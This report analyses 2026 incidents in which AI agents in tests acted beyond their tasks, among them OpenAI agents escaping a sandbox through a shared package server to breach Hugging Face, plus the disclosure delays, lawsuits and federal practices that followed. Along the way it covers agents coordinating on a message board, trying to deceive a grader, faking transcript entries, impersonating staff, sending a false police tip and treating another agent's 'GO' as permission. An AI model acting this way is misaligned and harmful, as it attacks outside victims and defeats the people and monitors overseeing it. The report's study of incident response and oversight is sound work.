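In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack, so it depended on the isolation of the test machines, and the isolation failed. Staff had seen signs of trouble since May. Two weeks before the attack, they decided to let an earlier round of the same test continue.

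### The attack and its discovery

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a specified flaw and has to build a working attack. An agent that succeeds retrieves a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. By the next day some had reached the public internet, and on 10 July one found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online.

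The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It detected the breach and shut it down on its own, the public broadcaster KQED reported. On 16 July it published a disclosure saying it had gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

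OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's agents were still running and had turned to the company's internal network, where a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 19 July. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. A victim with weaker security might not have learned of the break-in until then.

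On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and outside investigators published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### What the test plan assumed

Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them download it from a shared internal package server that could reach the internet. If an agent could make the server fetch something else, it had internet access, and if it could leave a note on the server, the other agents could read it.

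OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. That only partly excuses the company, because it was measuring how well its models could find and exploit flaws and should have expected them to look for some in the test's own equipment. OpenAI now accepts that no single barrier is fully reliable and that each should work independently of the others.

A classifier that blocks hacking requests would have spoiled the measurement. Monitoring the agents' chain of thought could have alerted staff without interfering in the task, but OpenAI's monitoring didn't yet cover these tests.

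OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its monitoring tools. Even so, a day would have been enough time to stop the tests.

### The warnings before the attack

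Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The table shows what its staff noticed and how they responded, according to the company's own account.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July server failure still didn't know about the board |
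| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents that were exchanging messages and probing the network through the package server | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The package server had failed, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the server, closed the known route and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff stopped the active ExploitGym runs and traced the link to Hugging Face the next day |

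The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend. The task was to attack the software in the exercise, but the agents had moved on to the equipment around it. That was a reason to stop the run even though no outsider was involved. A hacking test is bound to set off security alarms, and it was probably a relief to learn that the intruder was OpenAI's own agent, which may explain the decision.

In July the responders treated the damaged server as an ordinary security fault. They closed the route the agents had used, removed a shared login and told the server's maker about the flaw. None of this changed the agents' tendency to look for another route, and they found one within about a day of the restart. OpenAI had trained the main model while agents already had the message board and unintended internet access. Its training had also sometimes rewarded cheating, which made that behaviour more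 likely.

The on-call staff knew about the message board a week before the server failed, but the leaders responsible for the response did not. OpenAI's new plan therefore sets rules that should have existed before the test, covering which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

OpenAI also had difficulty stopping everything. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but it later found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. The company is now building tools that can halt a whole type of test at once.

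### Why the agents attacked

To study the agents' behaviour, OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

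Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym had 898 problems, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% came from this group. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and the agents rarely gave up.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the automated scorer would check how they got the flags. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face to search for records of other test runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues consider this, rather than stealing answers, the main motive for the break-in.

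In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag on the first day, so the attack did not even help the agents pass.

OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on agents searching for solutions online. The difference affects the remedy, because moving an answer key somewhere safer can protect it but won't stop an agent that already has the answer and is trying to find out how it will be graded. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting broken ones, would help in both cases. OpenAI is now training models to report broken tasks.

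The agents also influenced one another. Many noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board before the attack quickly joined in. A few agents refused to take part. One hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as permission. Developers train agents to work together, so they also need to teach them that a request from another agent isn't authorisation from a person.

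### What the outside investigators could see

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and reasoning. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually provided about 1,300, along with the contents of the main message board. They also interviewed nine researchers. Few outsiders get this much access to a developer's records.

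OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the models and their behaviour. The investigation did not cover whether the safeguards were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI had responded. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the decisions that staff made in May and June. That account is unflattering enough to be believable, but nobody independent has checked whether it is complete.

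The investigators couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they marked in the text. One marked removal concerned how the main model was trained and used.

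The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, even though it was one of the models in the attack. Its summaries were sometimes too charitable. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-sounding description. The investigators found no case of Sol deliberately lying but couldn't rule it out.

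They also couldn't be sure the records were complete. Agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions. All the fakes they found were small, obvious experiments, but a better fake would have been harder to detect. They did not learn why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

Their account of what the agents did is still fairly reliable. They traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that their transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Their findings on motive are less certain because they depend more on interpretation and on Sol's selection of examples.

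### The training pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and alignment work and tested its research systems for weaknesses. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days later.

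On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a wider pause, covering other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

At least some of this work has resumed. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which it could not have tested or sold as an agent without letting the model use tools. The launch doesn't show whether every suspended training run has restarted. In both pauses, OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

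### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September over the breach and other cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about what had happened and how it had responded.

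Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. His first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems and misled the public about the safety of its testing. His second claim is that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered a considerable number of people and that this danger outweighed the testing's social value. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes both claims.

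The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, including monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to return money or property gained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation.

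How much the penalties matter depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta says the breach was one of 80 known incidents. If the court counted each incident as one violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalty would be $2,500 × 80 × 2 = $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. An order to change how it tests models could cost it far more.

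Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the package server, so it could have foreseen another escape. OpenAI could reply that nobody knew about the flaws its agents used, but that would only explain why it couldn't have predicted the route.

The claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the allegation that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight. If it did promise constant oversight, OpenAI will have to explain why its chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on these tests.

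OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other labs have disclosed similar incidents, but that is a better reason to investigate them too than to drop the case against OpenAI. No court has ruled on the claims.

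### Whether candour can be punished

Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Probably nobody outside the company would have learned of the 27 June decision if OpenAI hadn't published it.

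A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that the next incident report should be shorter. Engineers might hesitate to record that they had considered stopping a run, which would also make it harder for the company to learn from the mistake.

Wijk and colleagues wrote that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. Still, investigators who need a developer's invitation have a reason to soften their reports, while readers of an independent report would want it to be as blunt as the evidence allows.

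However, OpenAI would have taken a large risk by staying silent. Hugging Face had gone to the police and found OpenAI's server name in its investigation. California can also subpoena documents, although it first has to know roughly what to ask for. Bonta also criticises OpenAI for withholding information, and his office says the company hasn't answered its detailed questions. The Iowa Attorney General's Office says a coalition of states has also demanded transparency about the breach.

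The investigation alone did not silence OpenAI, which made disclosures in October and November, after the subpoena but before the lawsuit. The deterrent effect on disclosure will be easier to judge from what OpenAI and its competitors publish about their next serious incidents.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends trying out a "safe harbor", or legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and combining it with independent investigations of serious incidents and mandatory reporting of near misses. California officials had said the breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. When reporting is voluntary, a company is freer to say nothing, and fear of a lawsuit has more influence on whether it reports.

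A narrow safe harbour for companies that report incidents would mostly keep careless ones from escaping punishment by confessing. California could agree not to use a company's report as evidence when seeking fines if the report was prompt and complete, but it could still prove its case from logs, witnesses and the victim's records. A company that left out an important fact would lose the protection. Victims could still claim compensation, and a judge could still order safer testing. California would give up little, because in a case like this one an order for safer testing would benefit the public more than fines.

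## Actions against outsiders that were found and reported late

Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents within days and shut them out itself. Other organisations didn't know that an AI agent had entered their systems, or sent them false information, until someone told them months later. Most of these incidents did little harm, but they are useful for measuring delays in detection and reporting, because the people affected usually depended on the developer to find the problem and tell them.

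### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it might have information and said it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. It left the name and contact fields blank.

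Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, open accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything that could have destructive consequences. Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reported that the instructions did not expressly forbid submitting forms. Any list of forbidden actions will have gaps like this. It would have been safer to let the model read strangers' websites but block it from sending anything to them.

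Four intervals, all starting on the day of the event, show how quickly a company dealt with an incident like this one. They end when somebody detects the event, when the affected party learns of it, when a government does, and when the public does.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after 18 July. It told the police on 7 October (day 81) and the White House and the public on 9 October (day 83).

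Slow detection therefore accounts for 72 of the 83 days. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have saved less than a week. Only better monitoring could have shortened the rest. Anthropic has stopped the automated test and built tools to detect and block this behaviour, according to Reporter.gr.

The police found Claude's false tip in the crime website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). They still called the two-month delay unacceptable. Their objection was reasonable, because if the tip had got through, detectives could have spent part of the summer looking for a nonexistent witness.

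### The Medicare portal and the visa forms

On 18 June an OpenAI model that was training to do medical research online got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that the model reached both public and non-public files. Officials said that the portal contains no individual medical information and that the underlying Medicare systems were safe. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

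The affected party was part of a government, so one message ended both those intervals. But the public accounts don't say when OpenAI discovered the access. If it found out in early September, it detected the problem late but reported it quickly. If it found out in June, it kept quiet for almost three months, which would be much worse. Outsiders can't tell which happened when a company publishes only the date of the event and the date of its phone call.

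An OpenAI executive said the company has since added monitoring so that staff can intervene immediately and stop training if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. The statement comes from a report from the Australian parliament, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Anthropic's models filed 20 applications in May and August. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

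Anthropic discovered this only in late September, according to the White House. If the company had noticed the first forms in May, it could have fixed the test and prevented the August filings. Anthropic classes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", where Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. A model that does this will probably do it again if the test stays the same, so each week without detection can add new incidents as well as prolong the old one.

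After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House said it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, but a company can't notify anyone of an incident it doesn't know about.

Outsiders sometimes find the activity first. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, searched the public records of a web security service and a Portuguese web archive for traces of AI agents. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed hacking attempt on a US Department of Education site. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), agents sent the site more than 200,000 requests on 17 June while looking for school statistics, and Transluce told the department on 25 September, 100 days later.

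Transluce thinks the tactics resemble earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but does not confidently attribute the attempt to the company. The department had therefore been warned but did not know which developer to question. Its traffic records could show where the requests came from but not what task the agents had been given, and only whoever ran the agents has the transcripts.

### The tests that Irregular ran

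Developers also rely on contractors, and then it becomes less clear who should have noticed. Irregular is a company that tests how well AI models can hack. Its tests led to break-ins by models from four developers:

- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had compromised three organisations. One model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems ran.
- OpenAI disclosed in early August that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited a real website. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that the model believed the site was part of the simulation.
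- Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw at another company. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.
- Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Each time, the model stopped once it worked out that the company was real.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the test behind most of the incidents. A model had to help a malicious employee of an invented company steal data from the company. The invented name happened to match a real domain, and the test machines had unintended internet access. Irregular had given the models the internal addresses of the simulated target. The models used those addresses in most runs, but in a handful they attacked the real site.

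Irregular says that its customers' later disclosures refer to the same issue and "are not materially separate incidents". That is a reasonable way to group them by cause, since one faulty setup can affect many tests. But the shared cause makes little difference to the organisations attacked, because each had to be notified, deal with an intrusion and change its passwords.

Irregular built the test environment and was the partner in the misunderstanding that left Claude's test machines connected to the internet. Either company could have found the error before the run by trying to open a public web page from one of the machines. This check takes a minute, but nobody did it, possibly because Irregular typically had only 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests.

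Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of turns into a run. Anthropic found a similarly low rate in its first review, with six problem runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Irregular adds that ordinary monitoring tools also flag legitimate runs.

This explains well why someone reading transcripts might miss a real attack, but it is a much weaker excuse for missing the network connection. If a test is supposed to be offline, any traffic to a public address is a fault, so a monitor doesn't have to decide whether an attack looks suspicious. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. For those, the tester can list the permitted addresses and stop the run when a model contacts anything else.

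Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. In a letter of 2 September, he complained that the company's reply had not answered these questions (Casar, 2026). The earliest of the three incidents went undetected for roughly three months, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. Casar saw nothing in the reply to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

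Even that review was incomplete. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in that had happened in January but that it found only in August, according to ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, citing Reuters. In a later and much larger scan, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first pass. Anthropic reported that this scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The larger scan is reassuring, but a company's first claim to have found every incident deserves some doubt.

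Irregular says it "ensured that the affected parties were notified" but doesn't say when or by whom. It waited to publish its own account until all the relevant customers had commented, out of respect for their processes. In early August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that the company had declined to say whether any other clients were affected.

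Google had already learned of the Gemini break-ins in July, according to the press report that Willison quotes. It confirmed them about six weeks after Irregular's refusal, once the Wall Street Journal had contacted it. Google said the hacks didn't warrant public disclosure because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped. That is at most a reason not to tell the public, and the three companies still needed to know that someone could get in with guessed or exposed passwords.

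A contract could assign these duties before a test starts. The contractor controls the network, so it should be responsible for isolating the machines and keeping the traffic logs. The developer should independently verify the isolation and review the transcripts, because it knows its model best. Both should be responsible for notifying anyone their test harms, though a call from either company would be enough, and no confidentiality clause should prevent that call.

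Irregular intends to document each test's setup with its customers, recheck invented names before every run, and agree in advance on how to share transcripts. These changes are sensible, but the published plan sets no deadline for telling a victim.

### Agents on Epoch AI's website

In October another tester's agents reached a real website, but this time the site's operator was monitoring it. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, was testing whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It told them to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to stop or give up. The problems were supposedly from FrontierMath, a test set run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Trajectory says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified this.

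On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live site for administrator passwords and private evaluation logs. Epoch noticed and set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that over three hours the agents sent 487 messages, some of them posing as real Epoch employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had planted, or more than three a second.

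Trajectory found out by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October, some agents recognised that the site was a copy and went back to the real one. After Trajectory blocked their route, they found another. Epoch agreed to another round from 26 October, knowing the agents would have internet access. Trajectory suspended all such tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

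Both organisations published reports on the same day. Epoch reported in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory admitted that it had started without Epoch's permission and had relied too much on the model's built-in safeguards, according to IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*. It also disclosed a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Companies tend to leave out such details, but other testers can learn from them. Any firm that runs agents unattended should know who takes over when the person in charge is ill.

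*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarises Epoch's three proposed minimum standards for testers as informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

Consent would have helped most in Trajectory's case, because Trajectory knew which website its agents were likely to visit. It would have helped less in Irregular's tests, where nobody meant to involve a real company. Consent is harder to get for a test on random web pages, like Anthropic's, because a tester can't ask every site on the internet for permission. The tester can instead copy the pages or prevent the model from submitting anything.

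Trajectory read the transcripts within a day, while Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip. Even reading transcripts the next morning is too late to stop an agent that makes three requests a second. Stopping it requires a person or program that watches the test as it runs and can end it.

Full reporting matters most when the two sides saw different things. Epoch had its traffic records and the agents' messages, while Trajectory had the transcripts and knew what instructions it had given. Neely argues that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. This is plausible, but it depends on the victim noticing and understanding the intrusion. Epoch studies AI and was equipped to do so, whereas the Philadelphia police had a strange message in a spam folder and could not have published a competing account.

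### The delays side by side

The table counts days from the event. Where only the month of the event is public, it gives the shortest and longest possible interval. Google's interval to publication, for example, is 110 days if the event happened on 31 May and 140 days if it happened on 1 May. "Unknown" means the companies' statements and the press accounts discussed above give no date. Meta has no row because the date of its model's break-in is unknown, so none of the four intervals can be calculated.

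| Incident | Event | Detection | Affected party told | A government told | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, OpenAI | 18 June | Unknown, at most 84 | 84 | 84 | 84–110 |
| Police tip, Anthropic | 18 July | 72 | 81 | 81 | 83 |
| First visa forms, Anthropic | May | About 4–5 months | At most 161 | At most 161 | 131–161 |
| Earliest break-in disclosed in July, Anthropic | April | 84–120 | Unknown | Unknown | 91–120 |
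| Break-in disclosed in September, Anthropic | January | 182–242 | Unknown | Unknown | 213–272 |
| Three companies, Google | May | 31–91 | Unknown | Unknown | 110–140 |
| Epoch's website, Trajectory Labs | 20 October | 0 by Epoch, 1 by Trajectory | 1 | Unknown | 24 |

The upper limit for the Medicare case is counted to 6 October, when the executive's comments show that the breach was already public. The last figure for Epoch's website is based on 13 November, the date Neely gives for the two reports.

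Anthropic's delays came mostly before it knew about the incidents, whereas Google had known about the Gemini break-ins for at least seven weeks before it confirmed them. Anthropic needed better monitoring, and Google needed a rule about what to do with what its monitoring found. A single figure for "time to disclosure" doesn't separate the time taken to detect an incident from the time taken to report it.

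A tester can find and report such actions much faster, as the UK government's AI Security Institute did. Between 25 and 28 July, its AI agents attacked real people and organisations during a hacking test. The institute had deliberately given them internet access, which was a mistake or at least a large risk. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute published an account on 4 August, ten days after the tests began. It ran the test and monitored the network itself, so it didn't have to wait for another company to check the logs, and unlike a developer, it had no product to protect.

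### Fifty-nine public incidents

As of 30 October, Manifold Security, a company that monitors AI agents, had compiled a larger set of 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The incidents date from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, so the delays in the table are not unusual.

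The disclosures also lacked detail. Companies fully explained the root cause in about 14 of the 59 incidents (24%) and named the exact model and version in about seven (12%). Without these details, a hospital that uses an agent from the same developer can't tell whether it is running the version involved in an incident, or whether the cause was a fault specific to another company's setup.

Manifold sells software that tracks what companies' agents do, Claw Times reported, so it gains if buyers think agents are dangerous and developers are secretive. That is a reason to check its classifications, particularly what it counts as a "full" explanation. Measuring the time between an event and its disclosure requires less judgment.

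A bigger problem is that Manifold can count only what became public. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models bypassed monitors or guardrails, most of them unpublished and without known tangible harm. Many would probably not meet Manifold's definition, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but nobody outside the companies can say how many would.

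The missing cases also distort the median delay. A count made on 30 October could include an agent's action on 1 September 2026 only if the company disclosed it within 59 days. If the company takes five months, the case is not yet counted, so the recent cases on the list are only those disclosed quickly. The median will probably rise as slower companies report, unless they never do.

### When a company may wait

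Companies have two good reasons to wait before reporting an incident: to confirm the facts and to fix the weakness. An alarm may be false, or the agent may belong to someone else, and a mistaken warning could send a small organisation's only engineer on a pointless search. Describing a flaw publicly before it is fixed can also lead criminals to exploit it. A security executive quoted by IT Brew would often tell the software's users before the public, to keep those users safe.

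Both reasons justify delaying publication far better than they justify delaying notice to the victim. If an agent got in through a weak password, only the victim can change it. To notify the victim, the developer needs to establish that its agent probably reached that organisation, which takes a log entry and an address. The developer can say in its first message that the rest is uncertain. Trajectory did this by the next morning.

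A company may also leave details out of its report. Anthropic's October report did not name the outside organisations, partly because some of them had asked it not to. Omitting the names protects the victims and withholds little information about the model.

Delaying a report to collect several incidents is much harder to justify. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reported that OpenAI admitted it often did this or held findings for a new model's system card. In one case, a model searched public code for other people's access keys and used them without permission. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* dates the incident to 15 May and reports that OpenAI discovered it ten days later. OpenAI published it on 16 September, 124 days after it happened and 114 days after discovering it.

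Under the framework that OpenAI announced with that report, any employee can flag such behaviour and ask the company to publish it, and the company can do so before it has found a fix. Technical staff still decide whether to publish. This is a clear improvement, but it mainly concerns publication, and the owner of a stolen key needs to know much sooner.

The absence of harm is a poor reason for a developer not to tell the victim, because the developer usually can't confirm it alone. It can see what its agent sent and received, but the victim knows what the files were and whether anything else changed. The victim's logs may also be deleted before it learns of the incident. TechRadar points out that organisations typically keep such logs for 90 days. With that policy, Services Australia would have had six days left to save its logs when OpenAI called, and an organisation whose systems Anthropic's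 model entered in January would have lost its logs months before anyone noticed. Even before anyone knows the cause, the developer can send a short message asking the victim to keep its logs, without revealing any weakness.

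## The US federal practices for incidents in training and testing

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act without instructions during training or testing. The agencies use the official term "super intelligence" for AI, but they mean agents like those OpenAI and Anthropic already run. CISA said the advice is particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. OpenAI's agents were unreleased and had reduced safeguards when they broke into Hugging Face.

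### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only policies, controls and measures that the operator imposed "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". A control near miss is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

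An agent can cause a control incident without affecting anyone outside the company. Switching off its own monitor in the developer's laboratory could count as one, even if the agent then does nothing else.

A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as the Hugging Face breach was. But an agent may cause a control incident without attacking any computer, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a robot arm it was supposed to leave alone.

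### Three tests of the word "uninstructed"

Under the definition, an action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it.

It is fairly easy to classify a case in which an agent files a real form instead of a practice one, as Anthropic's model did with US visa applications. Nobody directed the model to do this, and the agencies list unauthorised contact with outsiders among their examples. The only doubt is whether the action was "significant". One incomplete form that a clerk throws away might not be, but 20 sent to the State Department probably are.

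The definition gives a stranger result for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. Suppose a travel agent's AI reads a web page on which a thief has hidden an order to email him the customer's passport number, and it obeys. In a footnote, the agencies class this action as instructed, because an adversary gave the order, and they don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. Most people would say that nobody entitled to instruct the AI had done so. If the page's owner had meant no harm and had just written a confusing request for documents, the same email would be uninstructed, because there would be no adversary. The classification therefore depends on the intentions of whoever wrote the text, which the engineer on duty probably can't determine in the first hour.

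Careless instructions are harder still to classify. If a manager tells an agent to delete every file that nobody has opened for a year, and it deletes the company's tax records, the company has suffered a serious loss but not a control incident, because the agent did what she asked. If some of the files were locked and the agent used an administrator's password to delete them, it took a step she had not instructed.

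But suppose she had only told the agent to free up some space. It would then have chosen the tax records itself, and most employees would know not to touch them. Because the definition includes "implicit" policies, an investigator could call this a control incident. But an operator could also use the word "implicit" to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody had thought of until afterwards. The same problem arises in Irregular's tests, where models departed from the plan by attacking a real company, but Irregular had made the mistake easy by giving its invented target that company's name.

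### Prepare: technical controls and leadership sign-off

The agencies begin with technical controls. An agent should have access only to the data, tools and network addresses that its task requires. Where possible, it should run on machines that the company uses once and discards, and communicate with other agents only through channels meant for that purpose. OpenAI's July tests fell short because the agents used one shared server both to reach the internet and to leave each other notes. The agencies want developers to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also single out any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored.

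Someone therefore has to list everything the agent may use before a run. This slows research, because an agent that needs unlisted software on Saturday may have to wait until a person approves it on Monday. Researchers will be tempted to avoid the delay by approving far too much at the start.

Under the second practice, which concerns people, the organisation needs a severity scale, regular drills, outside auditors and evaluators to check its controls, and a channel through which outsiders can report an incident. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, so it could have used such a channel to report the attack to each large developer. Staff have to read these reports, many of which will be mistaken or concern someone else's agent.

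Senior leaders should also be satisfied with the level of risk before a training run, evaluation or deployment starts or resumes. According to the National Law Review, the organisation should do a structured risk assessment first, and one assessment can cover several runs. This takes executives' time and may delay a run by days, but whoever was on call would no longer make decisions like OpenAI's on 27 June to continue a test after agents had begun probing the network.

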